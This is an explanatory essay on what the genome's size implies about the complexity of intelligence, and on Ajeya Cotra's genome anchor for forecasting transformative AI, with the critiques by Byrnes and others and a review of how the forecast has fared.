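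Kurzweil also said that the cerebellum repeats a module with four types of neuron about ten billion times, and that the cortex repeats a more complicated module about a billion times. Myers and Novella objected that the copies differ, especially in their connections. Myers added that the genome doesn't specify these differences. If so, they must come from chance and experience, and a program could leave them to chance and experience too.

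### Windows Vista and a thousand insights

In June 2011, Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson about whether a small group with a self-improving AI could quickly take over the world. Hanson doubted it, largely because he thinks intelligence depends on a great many separate tools and pieces of knowledge, which no single group could accumulate alone. *Neuroscience basics for LessWrongians* (Hallquist, 2012) quotes Yudkowsky's reply that the brain can't be all that complicated. He said that at least 90% of the genome's 750 megabytes is junk, and that the brain is simpler than Microsoft's operating system Windows Vista. But he guessed that people would need about 1,000 deep mathematical insights to build a brain.

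Kurzweil and Yudkowsky therefore agreed that the design is small. Kurzweil thought this would make it manageable, but Yudkowsky thought that anything so small and so powerful must use its space very cleverly, so it might be hard to understand.

Hallquist doubted that the brain's design must contain deep insights just because it is small. He argued that if programmers had to fit Windows into much less space, they would reuse code and find tricks that worked only for their situation. This would make Windows smaller without revealing any principles for building a better operating system.

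One of his readers disagreed, citing a research project that aimed to do the work of Windows, Office, a web browser and an email program in about 20,000 lines of code. Windows Vista alone is usually said to have about 50 million. According to the reader, the project's code was also unusually flexible. Its programmers could make a window rotate by adding two lines, because the same small set of drawing routines produced everything on the screen. This supports Yudkowsky's view that a very short program often rests on good general ideas. It also suggests that the size of an existing program is a poor guide to the size of the shortest one that would do the same job.

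Hallquist's other objection came from the brain's specialisation. He describes a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks who could see that a glove had "five outpouchings" but couldn't say what it was. Recognising a glove feels effortless, but it depends on particular parts of the brain. Damage to each of two other areas causes a different language problem. Hallquist inferred that many regions have their own specialised wiring, and that some of it is complicated.

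The size of the genome doesn't rule this out. Yudkowsky counted 52 major areas on each side of the cortex. If the two sides share a design, and all of the brain's 2 to 16 megabytes went to these areas, each area could have 38 to 308 kilobytes of its own, or thousands of lines of code at Kurzweil's 25 bytes per line. So the same number of bytes could describe one learning method with slight local adjustments or 52 quite different devices, and only evidence about the brain itself can show which is right.

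### The difference from chimpanzees

Michael Nielsen, in *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to his online textbook on neural networks, tried to get a smaller bound by counting only what distinguishes people from chimpanzees:

1. The two genomes differ at about 125 million letters, which hold 250 million bits.
2. Perhaps half of that concerns the brain, which leaves 125 million bits, or about 16 megabytes.
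3. English text carries about one bit per letter, so this equals 125 million letters of English, or 25 million words.

That is about 30 times the length of the King James Bible. Nielsen thinks no single person could understand a text that long, but a group of specialists could. Describing the finished brain would take about half a billion times as much information, if each connection takes ten numbers to describe.

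Nielsen acknowledges that the half in the second step is a guess. His total is probably much too high, because most of the differences have no effect. The single-letter changes to functional DNA on the human line come to at most 2.3 megabytes, so assigning half of that to the brain, as he does, would give little more than a megabyte.

But a list of differences from a chimpanzee isn't a design for a human brain. Software companies often distribute an update as a short file that lists only the changes to the previous version. The file may turn a mediocre program into an excellent one, but it is useless to someone who doesn't have the previous version. In terms of description length,

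*K*(human) ≤ *K*(chimpanzee) + *K*(human | chimpanzee) + *c*

where *c* is the length of a fixed program that applies the changes. Nielsen estimated only the second term on the right. An engineer starting from nothing needs the first one as well, unless the part that people share with chimpanzees doesn't matter for intelligence or engineers have already reinvented it.

Nielsen saw part of this problem. He conceded that human brains might be only a minor upgrade to chimpanzee brains, in which case the most important principles would be in the DNA that both species share. But he guessed that they lie mostly in the DNA that differs.

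Nielsen also took seriously the opposite view, held by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, that intelligence comes from many simple but very different processes working together, with no single principle behind it. The evidence for this view includes the brain's many specialised regions and the behaviours found in every culture, such as music, dance and swearing. Nielsen replied that variety can have a simple cause. Stars, planets and comets move in very different ways, and people had no reason to expect one explanation for all of them until Newton found it. This example shows that intelligence could have a simple explanation, but it isn't evidence that it does.

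Nielsen didn't expect anyone to find a program for intelligence of a thousand lines or fewer. He thought researchers should search as if one existed, because optimists try more things. He ended by quoting the mathematician Jack Schwartz, who said in the 1980s that some of the hoped-for developments might be "one hundred Nobel prizes away".

### The genome as source code

Drawing conclusions about AI programs from DNA requires deciding which part of an AI corresponds to the genome. Steven Byrnes proposed an answer in a 2021 piece on artificial general intelligence (AGI), *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. He used the example of an AI that learns to play the video game Pac-Man.

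| Human being | Pac-Man AI |
|---|---|
| Genome | The code for training and running the AI |
| Learning during a lifetime | Training |
| How an adult thinks and acts | The trained AI |

Evolution doesn't appear in the table because the engineers who write the code take its place. On this analogy, the genome's size is some evidence of how much code they need. The engineers don't have to write down what an adult knows, just as nobody has to write down the millions of parameters of a trained network.

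Byrnes expects people to write this code themselves instead of searching for it automatically. He thinks automatic search suits programs that run quickly and are too complicated to design by hand, such as one that labels photographs. Such a program can process thousands of images per second, and it has to capture many details, such as the shapes and colours of trucks. By contrast, testing a learning algorithm can take weeks on a supercomputer, and its principles are few and general, such as that something seen once will probably appear again. He adds that people invented every well-known learning algorithm directly.

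Language models are a partial exception. A trained model can pick up a new task from a few examples in its input, an ability it acquired in training without anyone programming it. Byrnes acknowledged this ability in GPT-3 but doubted that such learning would be enough for AGI. Later models do much more of it, so the claim that people have to design the learning algorithm looks less secure now than it did in 2021.

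The analogy also overlooks what each kind of code relies on. An engineer's training code can be short because it uses millions of lines of code that other people wrote for libraries, compilers and an operating system. The genome likewise relies on the chemistry of living cells, which a programmer would have to simulate to run the genome's instructions as they stand. The laws involved are fairly simple, so the program might not be very long, but running it would take far too much computation. A newborn's brain contains roughly 4 × 10^25 atoms, and molecular simulations usually advance in steps of about 10^−15 seconds. Even allowing for the brain's small size at first, simulating nine months of development would take at least 10^47 updates of an atom's position, whereas training GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP.

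Engineers therefore have to replace the chemistry with shortcuts, which can be longer or shorter than the rules they replace. Much of the brain's DNA probably deals with problems that a computer doesn't have, such as getting an axon to grow towards its target, whereas a programmer could connect two artificial neurons in one line of code. The size of the brain's design is a reasonable hint about the size of a program, but it sets neither a minimum nor a maximum.

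### Byrnes's simple core of intelligence

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) argued for the much stronger conclusion that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has discovered yet and that large language models lack. His main evidence is the human cortex, which he regards as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts out random. Even readers who reject that description, he says, should accept that the whole brain's algorithm is simple enough to fit in a small genome. People with the same, unmodified brain design went on to invent farming, science and rockets.

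A reader of the post was surprised that anyone would consider the brain's algorithm so simple. Byrnes replied that he has two stronger arguments than the size of the genome. The first is the range of things people can learn. Rocket engineering resembles our ancestors' activities, such as toolmaking and tracking animals, only loosely. They share very general features, such as that patterns recur and that things consist of other things, and Byrnes argued that an algorithm that assumes only that much can't be terribly intricate. The second argument, which he considers stronger still, is that the cortex learns from scratch and looks much the same everywhere.

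Byrnes's ranking is sensible, because both of these arguments concern how the brain learns, whereas the byte count only limits how much information the genome can hold. Neither argument proves that the learning algorithm is simple, though. A mind can be general because it has one powerful method or hundreds of useful ones that each apply to many subjects. Uniformity doesn't guarantee simplicity either, since a circuit that repeats everywhere can still be complicated. Byrnes says that the cortex has about six layers with different types of neuron, and that dozens of theories disagree about what the layers do.

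Byrnes also pointed out that much of the brain's design is irrelevant to AI. An engineer can ignore the brain's instructions for contracting the muscles used in vomiting, controlling the heart rate, and reacting to large hairy spiders. Byrnes doesn't expect people to understand the brain's algorithm in full until after superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than people at figuring things out in essentially every domain. Excluding the irrelevant parts helps his case because it leaves fewer megabytes for the part that matters. If the brainstem and hypothalamus account for more than half of the brain's DNA, as they might, the learning part could take up less than half of the 2 to 16 megabytes.

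Even one megabyte leaves room for many ideas, though. At Kurzweil's 25 bytes per line, it holds 40,000 lines of code. If a typical innovation in machine learning took 100 lines, a megabyte could hold 400 of them, and the full 2 to 16 megabytes could hold 800 to 6,400. Yudkowsky's thousand insights would fit in all but the low end of that range.

In the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, one reader suggested a more modest 20 innovations, each of which might be hard to find and make an AI somewhat smarter. This affects how suddenly a new kind of AI would arrive. Byrnes guesses that once such an AI does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence will take between zero and 30 person-years of research. The reader argued that evolution works by small improvements, so each of the brain's innovations must have been useful without the later ones. Researchers who rediscovered only some of them should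 therefore also get something useful.

Another reader replied with the example of the steam engine, which inventors developed gradually from cruder machines that all worked. Somebody who copies a modern engine part by part, however, may get nothing to move until the last part is in place. Both readers could be right, depending on whether researchers retrace evolution's steps or copy the finished brain. In either case, the number of innovations matters more than the number of bytes, and it can't be inferred from the genome's size.

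Researchers may also have already found most of the core. A third reader cited the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who thinks machine-learning models have "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". The reader also noted that several differently designed language models perform about equally well, which suggests that the details of the algorithm matter less than the amount of data and computation. Someone replied that the models might share a limit because they share a general approach. If Millidge is right, the small size of the genome no longer implies that a much better algorithm remains to be discovered.

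### Short programs that are hard to find

A short program can take a very long time to find. The blogger Malmesbury made this objection to the argument from the genome in January 2025. For example, suppose we know that the key to an encrypted file is a random string of 32 bytes, which would fit on one line of this page. There are 2^256, or about 10^77, possible keys. A billion computers that each tried a billion keys per second would need about 10^51 years to go through them all.

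Finding a good learning algorithm is easier than guessing a key. Researchers can test an imperfect algorithm, see that it works better than the last one and improve it, whereas a wrong key gives no sign of how close it is. Evolution must have found the brain's design through a series of such improvements. But how much partial success helps depends on the problem, and it can differ enormously between two programs of equal length.

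Byrnes accepts that simple ideas can be hard to discover. His argument depends on this, because critics could otherwise ask why nobody has found the core of intelligence despite decades of work and billions of dollars. His examples include wheeled suitcases, which people could have made long before they did, and the study of cause and effect in statistics, which confused researchers for decades until Judea Pearl and others developed an elegant framework.

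Another of his examples was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was still unproved when he wrote in 2025, despite a million-dollar prize. He argued that such a hard problem needn't have a complicated solution, because many proofs that took a lot of work to discover look elegant in hindsight. The hypothesis can be stated in one sentence, but you can't tell from its length how much work a proof requires.

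In a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued against Byrnes that language models have a simple core too, and that a 30-page guide could explain much of how they work. Thirty pages of text take up about 90 kilobytes, less than a twentieth of even the low estimate for the brain's design. Yet it took many years of research to get from the basic idea to current models. Greenblatt also thinks the brain is far more complicated than a language model. He therefore expects any new approach to be weak and inefficient at first, perhaps combined with language models, and to improve over years.

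Byrnes replied that the brain's complexity is easy to overstate. In a note added in July 2026, he also says that the usual story, in which language models needed a long series of algorithmic improvements, is somewhat misleading. He says the improvements came from features that brain-like AI wouldn't share, particularly the models' reliance on huge amounts of data and computation. That might explain why brain-like AI would need less refinement once it worked, but it doesn't explain how long people would take to find the idea.

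### From a size to a date

To turn the length of a program into a date, a forecaster also needs to know how fast people can write it. When Alan Turing did the calculation in 1950, he guessed that a machine able to pass for a human in conversation would need no more than a billion binary digits of storage. He reckoned he could produce about 1,000 digits of program a day, and wrote that sixty people could therefore finish in about 50 years, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket".

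The same calculation with Kurzweil's million lines gives an absurdly early date. A programmer who completes ten lines of tested code a day writes about 2,500 a year, so a hundred programmers would need four years. The world has had enough programmers for decades, but they didn't know which lines to write, and the calculation leaves out the time needed to find out.

The size of the genome also hasn't changed. Since the 1950s, biologists have known roughly how much DNA a human cell contains. If that amount by itself implied that people would discover the algorithm within 20 years, it would have implied the same thing in 1960 and in 1990. Any argument for a date has to rely on something that changes over time, such as the speed of computers or the state of neuroscience.

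Kurzweil's dates came from his belief that information technology improves exponentially. Press reports of his 2010 talk said he predicted that people would reverse-engineer the brain by 2020, but he corrected this to two decades, or about 2030. Myers asked why he didn't say five years, or fifty. A forecaster can get a date from an exponential trend only if they know where it started and how far it has to go, and Kurzweil had no measure of how much of the brain people already understood. This was the best of Myers's objections, and it applies even if all of Kurzweil's byte counts are correct.

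Novella thought some problems also get harder as people make progress. Reading the last tenth of the human genome was about as difficult as reading the first, so faster machines sped up the work predictably. With other problems, each further 1% of improvement might be ten times as hard as the one before, which would cancel out exponential growth in the tools. His example was speech recognition, which had stalled in 2010. Neural networks restarted progress within a few years, so a problem that seems to be getting harder may only need a better method. Novella declined to give a date for an artificial brain.

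The Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen argued in 2011 that human-level AI won't arrive by 2045. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, he thought the software would require a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate brains, or something equivalent built from scratch, and that the understanding was unlikely to come in time. This last claim is about the pace of research, so the genome's size can neither support nor refute it.

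In June 2025, Byrnes wrote that the next kind of AI would "probably" arrive in 5 to 25 years (2030 to 2050), but added, "But who knows!" His reasons have little to do with the genome. He thinks five years could be enough because language models went from almost nothing in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023, and deep learning was a minor field as recently as 2012. He thinks it could take 25 years because simple ideas can stay undiscovered, and he doubts it will take less than five, given how far he thinks current research has got.

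That forecast also assumes that language models won't reach superintelligence themselves and will contribute to research only as tools, like search engines or programming software. A popular counterargument, which Byrnes doubts, is that language models will discover the next kind of AI. If AI systems can do a substantial share of the search for a better learning algorithm, they could find one sooner than Byrnes expects, whether its design takes up one megabyte or sixteen.

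## The genome anchor in Cotra's forecast

Cotra forecast how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020. Computation has a price and a growth rate, so she did not have to guess when people would find the right program.

### How the forecast works

Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, explains that Cotra treated the human brain as proof that some amount of computation is enough for general intelligence. The amount is hard to pin down because one could count the computation in the few decades a brain takes to mature, or in the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that produced it. Cotra made a separate estimate for each way of counting and gave each of these "anchors" a probability.

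| Anchor | What it takes from biology | Median training compute | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 FLOP | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | The brain's computing speed | 10^31 FLOP | 20% |
| Genome | The brain's computing speed and the genome's size | 3 × 10^33 FLOP | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The brain's computing speed | 3 × 10^34 FLOP | 30% |
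| Neural network, long horizon | The brain's computing speed | 10^38 FLOP | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 FLOP | 10% |

The other 10% covers the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low. That anchor multiplies the 10^16 seconds since neurons first appeared by 10^25 FLOP per second, the combined rate of 10^21 tiny worms if each performed 10,000 FLOP per second.

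Cotra gave most of the weight to the three neural network anchors. All three assume a model that does about ten times as much computation per second as the brain and has as many parameters as an ordinary network that does that much computation, about 3 × 10^14. The anchors differ in horizon length, meaning how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better. A model that answers customers' questions can learn from single replies, so its horizon may be a few seconds. If the skill is learning a new trade over several months, each test of a change takes months, and the model has to run the whole time.

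A long task doesn't always need a long horizon. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky gives the example of a model that learns to write a good next sentence and can then write an essay one sentence at a time. He thought Cotra's treatment of this point made her estimates too high.

According to Epoch AI, Cotra estimated when someone could afford the training by assuming that the price of compute would halve about every 2.5 years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years from 2025 until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP, and that better algorithms would halve the compute required every two to three years. Together with the anchors, these assumptions gave an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

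### The calculation

The idea behind the genome anchor is that evolution searched among short genomes, not among large brains. If researchers could search in the same way, they would have far fewer numbers to adjust. Cotra used these inputs:

- The number of parameters, *P*, is 7.5 × 10^8, one for each byte of the genome.
- The running speed, *F*, is 10^16 FLOP per subjective second. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process what a person processes in one second, such as three or four words of text. Cotra put the brain's own speed at about 10^15 FLOP per second and added a factor of ten in case engineers' designs are less efficient.
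- The horizon length, *H*, is between 1 and 32 subjective years, with every doubling equally likely. The middle of that range is about 5 years, or 1.6 × 10^8 seconds.

The horizon is long because natural selection acts on a genome only through how a whole life turns out. According to Epoch AI, this is why there is only one genome anchor, while the neural network anchor has three versions.

The formula for training compute is

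*F* × *H* × *KP*^*α*

where *KP*^*α* is the number of data points, each lasting one horizon. *K* and *α* determine how the amount of data rises with the number of parameters. In the simplest case both are 1, so the model needs one data point per parameter, and the result is

10^16 × (1.6 × 10^8) × (7.5 × 10^8) = 1.2 × 10^33 FLOP

That is 750 million trials of five years each, or as much experience as 120 million people have by the age of 32.

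Elsewhere in her report, Cotra uses 1,700 for *K* and 0.8 for *α*. With those values, the model needs about 29 data points per parameter, and the total is 3.4 × 10^34 FLOP. Her median of 3 × 10^33 FLOP lies between the two results. She gave *K* and *α* probability distributions instead of fixed values, so no single calculation reproduces her figure exactly.

The long-horizon neural network anchor's estimate of training compute is about 30,000 times higher than the genome anchor's, mainly because it assumes a model with 400,000 times as many parameters. The genome anchor is therefore realistic only if transformative AI is possible with so few parameters.

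### What the 750 million could stand for

Taken literally, the hypothesis is that researchers with 2020 methods and a few years of effort could design a model that runs as fast as a brain but has only 750 million parameters. Cotra was quite sceptical of this. Each parameter would have to take part in about 13 million operations per subjective second, compared with 0.1 to 1,000 in an ordinary network running at human speed. She thought that cutting the parameters this much would be a step back towards ordinary programming, because researchers would have to supply the structure that training normally finds. If they could easily do this, they would already have done so to save money. Even with the right design, gradient descent might do a poor job of finding good parameter values.

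The genomic networks that Shuvaev and colleagues built are small examples of such a design. They worked on tasks such as Atari games at up to a few thousand-fold compression, but the genome anchor requires 400,000-fold compression. Shuvaev and colleagues also had to train the large network directly in every cycle, a step that the anchor's low parameter count is supposed to make unnecessary.

Cotra found a looser version more plausible. In this version, researchers train an ordinary network of 3 × 10^14 parameters mostly on short examples, such as predicting the next word, but a few abilities, such as learning a new job efficiently, might still need long trials. The genome contains whatever evolution learned from whole lifetimes, so its size could indicate how many long trials the network needs. By her formula, only one or two examples in a million would be long, but they would account for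 most of the computation. The long trials alone would take about 10^33 FLOP, compared with a median of 10^31 FLOP for the short-horizon anchor.

This version doesn't need a strange new design, but it relies on a loose link between bytes and trials. Much of the genome concerns the liver or the immune system, and engineers can write some of the rest by hand. Cotra remained somewhat sceptical and didn't think the genome was clearly better than other ways of guessing the number of long trials. She gave the anchor 10%, mostly because of this version.

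### The mouse calculation

Cotra had another reason to doubt both versions. If so few parameters or trials were enough, a system needing less compute, with the abilities of a small animal, should already have existed in 2020. Her test case was a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person, which takes hours of play, and she set the horizon at one hour. Mice can learn fairly complex behaviour, and she estimated that a mouse's brain runs at about 10^12 FLOP per second. She assumed that a model running at a tenth of that rate would be enough.

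A mouse's genome is about the same size as a person's, so the genome anchor again implies 750 million parameters. At one data point for each, training would take

10^11 × 3,600 × (7.5 × 10^8) = 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP

At 10^17 FLOP per dollar, that is less than $3 million (Cotra gives $2.25 million). For an ordinary network with 3 billion parameters, her formula gives about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or $200 million. If ordinary networks were the right guide, it was no surprise that nobody had built a machine that learns video games, because nobody had a good reason to spend $200 million on one. But laboratories would gladly have spent $3 million, and several had tried to train models that learn efficiently. No model could yet learn a complex skill over several minutes, and this seemed to her "substantial evidence against this hypothesis".

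That fact is out of date. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* cites measurements by METR, which tests how long a task AI systems can complete. By February 2026, these systems could do most tasks that take people seconds, were moving through tasks that take hours, and had almost reached tasks that take a day. The best models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. These tasks, though not video games, usually require a model to work out how an unfamiliar program behaves, try changes and use what it has found.

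This is only weak evidence for the genome anchor. Cotra's test was whether a model with 750 million parameters could learn this way after about 3 × 10^23 FLOP of training. The models that now succeed have far more parameters and took far more compute to train, which fits her estimate for ordinary networks better.

Their success also casts doubt on the long horizon. Engineers trained these models mainly to predict the next token, and then on tasks far shorter than a year, without running 750 million trials of five years each. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander doubts that transformative AI needs a horizon of years, because most human projects are shorter or can be split up. He mentions a guess from the AI Futures team, another group of forecasters, that AI could seriously start improving itself with a horizon of a few weeks to a few months. Replacing five years with one month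 would cut the genome anchor sixtyfold, to about 2 × 10^31 FLOP.

### Counting only the brain's part of the genome

In a footnote, Cotra says a more careful version would consider what fraction of the genome concerns the relevant features of brain development. If a tenth of the genome is functional and a tenth of that concerns the brain's design, the count falls to 7.5 megabytes, within the 2 to 16 megabytes estimated for that design.

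The effect on the date depends on how fast effective compute grows, that is, the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If it grows by a factor of *g* each year, a hundredfold cut brings the date forward by

log 100 / log *g*

years. Cotra expected *g* to be about 3.6, and later data for the early 2020s put it at 10.7.

| Parameters | Training compute | Years sooner at 3.6-fold growth | Years sooner at 10.7-fold growth |
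|---|---|---|---|
| 750 million (whole genome) | 1.2 × 10^33 FLOP | – | – |
| 75 million (functional tenth) | 1.2 × 10^32 FLOP | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 7.5 million (a tenth of that for the brain) | 1.2 × 10^31 FLOP | 3.6 | 1.9 |

The table assumes one data point per parameter. With *α* at 0.8, a hundredfold cut in parameters reduces the data only fortyfold, which moves the forecast 2.9 years earlier at the slower growth rate and 1.6 years earlier at the faster one. The running speed doesn't change in either case, because it is based on the brain, not the genome.

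Using bytes as the unit is also rather arbitrary, because there is no biological reason to equate one byte with one parameter. Counting one parameter per bit would raise the total eightfold and delay the date by 1.6 years at 3.6-fold annual growth. That would cancel most of the effect of leaving out non-functional DNA.

The dispute about junk DNA hardly matters for this forecast. Replacing ENCODE's estimate that 80% of the genome is functional with the 8.2% estimated by Rands and colleagues moves the anchor's date by less than two years. Cotra allowed for an error of about a thousandfold in either direction when she set the number of parameters. She also gave the anchor only a tenth of the weight, so moving its date by 3.6 years would move a weighted average of all the anchors' dates by about five months.

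### Byrnes's objection

Byrnes compares the genome to an AI's source code, and he thinks the anchor matches the genome with the wrong part of an AI system. He explained the difference in comments on Cotra's draft, roughly as follows.

| In biology | In AI, according to Byrnes | In AI, according to the genome anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Genome | Code and the settings engineers choose | Trained parameters |
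| One lifetime | One complete training run | One trial within a training run |
| Many lifetimes | Engineers trying out designs | One complete training run |

He argued that most of what an adult knows comes from experience, so the size of the genome indicates at most how complicated the learning algorithm is. The anchor would make sense if people learned nothing after birth, because the genome would then have to contain everything an adult knows, and a model would need enough parameters to hold that much.

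Byrnes guessed, without claiming much basis for it, that engineers would need 10 to 100 complete training runs to find good settings. If one run takes as much computation as a brain performs in 30 years, about 10^24 FLOP, the total is 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP instead of the genome anchor's 10^33. Another commenter estimated that putting this lower total into Cotra's model and changing nothing else would give about a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2035.

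Zach Stein-Perlman objects on similar grounds in *Biological bounds on requirements for human-level AI*, where he writes that Cotra's genome anchor "makes no sense to me".

Whether Byrnes's objection holds depends on whether people write the learning algorithm or training produces it. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, he expects people to write it. Cotra considered that relatively unlikely, because researchers had used gradient descent for decades without making it dramatically more data-efficient. She expected them to use gradient descent to train a model that develops its own, better way of learning, in which case the trained parameters would do part of what the genome does.

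Language models give Cotra some support, since they learn from the text in their prompts by methods that nobody programmed. But the parameters that hold these methods also store the models' knowledge of history, chemistry and everything else. The genome doesn't store such knowledge, so there is no reason for the total number of parameters to match its size. Byrnes's objection therefore succeeds against the literal version of the anchor. It is weaker against the looser version, which uses the genome only to estimate how many long trials a much larger network needs.

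One reviewer of Cotra's draft proposed modelling both levels together. Each complete training run would adjust the parameters and also count as one step in the search for better settings. The genome's size would then affect the number of runs, and the number of synapses would affect how much computation each run needs.

### The lifetime anchor

Byrnes's comparison leads to the anchor that Cotra weighted least. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP per second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, performs 10^24 FLOP. That is only ten times the training compute of AlphaStar, a 2019 system that played the video game StarCraft.

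Cotra thought the true requirement would be much higher than 10^24 FLOP. Existing models needed far more experience than a person gets. GPT-3 was trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of text, and AlphaStar on about 10,000 lifetimes of play. Babies might also inherit useful expectations about faces, language or physics, which a model would have to acquire. And if 10^24 FLOP were enough, some rich company would probably have trained a transformative model already. She raised the estimate about a thousandfold and then reduced the probability of amounts that companies could easily have afforded, which brought the median to 10^28 FLOP.

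Byrnes argued for a much lower figure in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021). He assumed for the sake of argument that human intelligence depends on an undiscovered learning algorithm that deep neural networks lack, a view he later defended in *Foom & Doom 1*. This assumption answers several of Cotra's points, because the amount of data that deep networks need would be weak evidence of how much a different algorithm needs, and companies can't use an algorithm that nobody knows.

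He also thought the thousandfold increase counted the same inefficiency twice. 10^15 FLOP per second is already an estimate of what a computer would need to imitate the brain's neurons. On the hardware he considered, that would take about 200 kilowatts, while a brain uses about 20 watts. The computer is therefore already 10,000 times less efficient before anyone adds a penalty for human engineering.

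Byrnes expected the right factor to be well below one, because engineers wouldn't have to imitate neurons. For example, 30 neurons might form a loop that a wave of activity circles repeatedly. Simulating each neuron and its connections takes many operations, but a programmer who knows what the loop does can replace it with one line of code that calculates a sine wave.

He thought it plausible (a probability above 25%) that training would cost less than $10 million and that industrial systems would follow within ten years of the discovery. Deep learning had taken about seven years to get from AlexNet, the image-recognition network that made it popular in 2012, to the language model GPT-2 in 2019. He guessed that a new method would take three to six years, because the chips, money and trained people would already be available.

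By 2022, Google had trained its language model PaLM with about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, more than a brain performs in 32 years. PaLM wasn't transformative, which is evidence that deep learning in 2022 was less efficient than human learning. But it isn't evidence against Byrnes, who was writing about an algorithm that PaLM didn't use. In his version of the anchor, the date of transformative AI depends on when somebody discovers that algorithm, and hardly at all on compute.

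### How the forecast has fared

The main review of Cotra's dates started from a revised version of her model. In 2023, Tom Davidson added the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025, John Crox compared Davidson's inputs with data from Epoch AI. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* applies Crox's findings to Cotra's original forecast.

Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Their largest error was in algorithmic progress, which they put at about 30% a year when the measured rate was about 200%. They made a smaller error by leaving out the growing length of training runs, and they were close on spending and the price of compute. Over five years, the gap in growth rates compounds to a factor of about 230, which is larger than the effect of counting only the brain's part of the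 genome.

Cotra based her figure for algorithmic progress mainly on a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who found that the compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to two or three years, partly because researchers could aim directly at a narrow image benchmark but not at transformative AI. She also said she had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model. According to Alexander, later research showed that the rate varies by a factor of ten between tasks and is much faster at the frontier of AI. Her adjustment explains only part of the error, because halving every 16 months is still just a 1.7-fold improvement a year.

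The genome anchor's date depends far more on the growth rate of effective compute than on the number of parameters. For 2025, Cotra assumed a training run costing $1 billion at 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, or 4 × 10^26 FLOP. Her trends for later years, with the anchor's requirement halving every three years, imply that effective compute would grow only about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, the largest training run reaches the anchor's median in about 2042. At the measured rates of 3.6-fold a year for compute and threefold for algorithms, it does so in about 2029, or in 2032 with Cotra's thousandfold cap on total algorithmic improvement for this anchor. Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's model and got a similar date, 2030.

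The mix of anchors mattered much less. Alexander reports that removing every anchor except a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the estimates, because the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out. He is unsure whether this was good design or luck.

Other critics had objected to the method. Yudkowsky distrusted the anchors and expected some new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant before the 2050s. Alexander found that no such approach had emerged by early 2026, though he thinks Yudkowsky was right to expect earlier dates. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argued in 2022 that the model was overconfident because it used single values for the rates of progress in hardware and algorithms. Cotra's published range gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as many forecasters now expect.

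Cotra fixed the size of the transformative model in advance. The blogger nostalgebraist points out that, as a result, a discovery that smaller models do better with more data can make her forecast later, even though it reduces the compute needed for good AI. The same is true of the genome anchor, where *P* stays at 750 million whatever researchers learn about training.

Epoch AI objects more generally that the six anchors together span more than 20 orders of magnitude and are hard to test against the past. Crox could check the growth rates because new data on them arrive every year. The genome anchor's parameter count yields no predictions about weaker systems without further assumptions, such as those Cotra added for the mouse.

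## Whether evolution was the brain's pretraining

Cotra raised her lifetime estimate about a thousandfold, partly because AI models need far more experience than people do. Some researchers think this comparison is unfair to the models. They argue that evolution trained the human brain for hundreds of millions of years, so a newborn resembles a pretrained model. The usual reply is that the genome is far too small to hold what such training would have produced.

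### How large the gap is

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel assumes a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. Over 16 waking hours a day for 18 years, that comes to 210 million words, which he rounds to 200 million tokens. Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times that amount, and a hundred trillion is 500,000 times. Alibaba trained its 2025 open model, Qwen 3, on 36 trillion tokens.

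Patel finds a similar gap in driving, which a teenager can learn in about 20 hours. Even counting the 16 years the teenager has spent looking at the world and moving through it, Patel puts the gap at a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. This is plausible for Tesla, whose customers have driven about ten billion miles with its driving software switched on. At 30 miles an hour, that is 330 million hours, or 3,600 times the 93,000 hours that a 16-year-old has been awake. The same calculation for Waymo's 200 million driverless miles gives a ratio of only about 70, though Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles.

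A count of words leaves out most of what a person perceives. Patel thinks the other senses would bring the total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. A 2026 post on an AI discussion forum, which argues that the gap is much smaller than it seems, gets a far higher figure by counting bits. The retina sends the brain roughly 10 million bits a second, which comes to 2.4 × 10^15 bits by the age of 12, with a small allowance for the second eye. Forty trillion tokens of text, at four bits each, hold about 1.6 × 10^14 bits. By this measure, the child has received 15 times as much information as the model.

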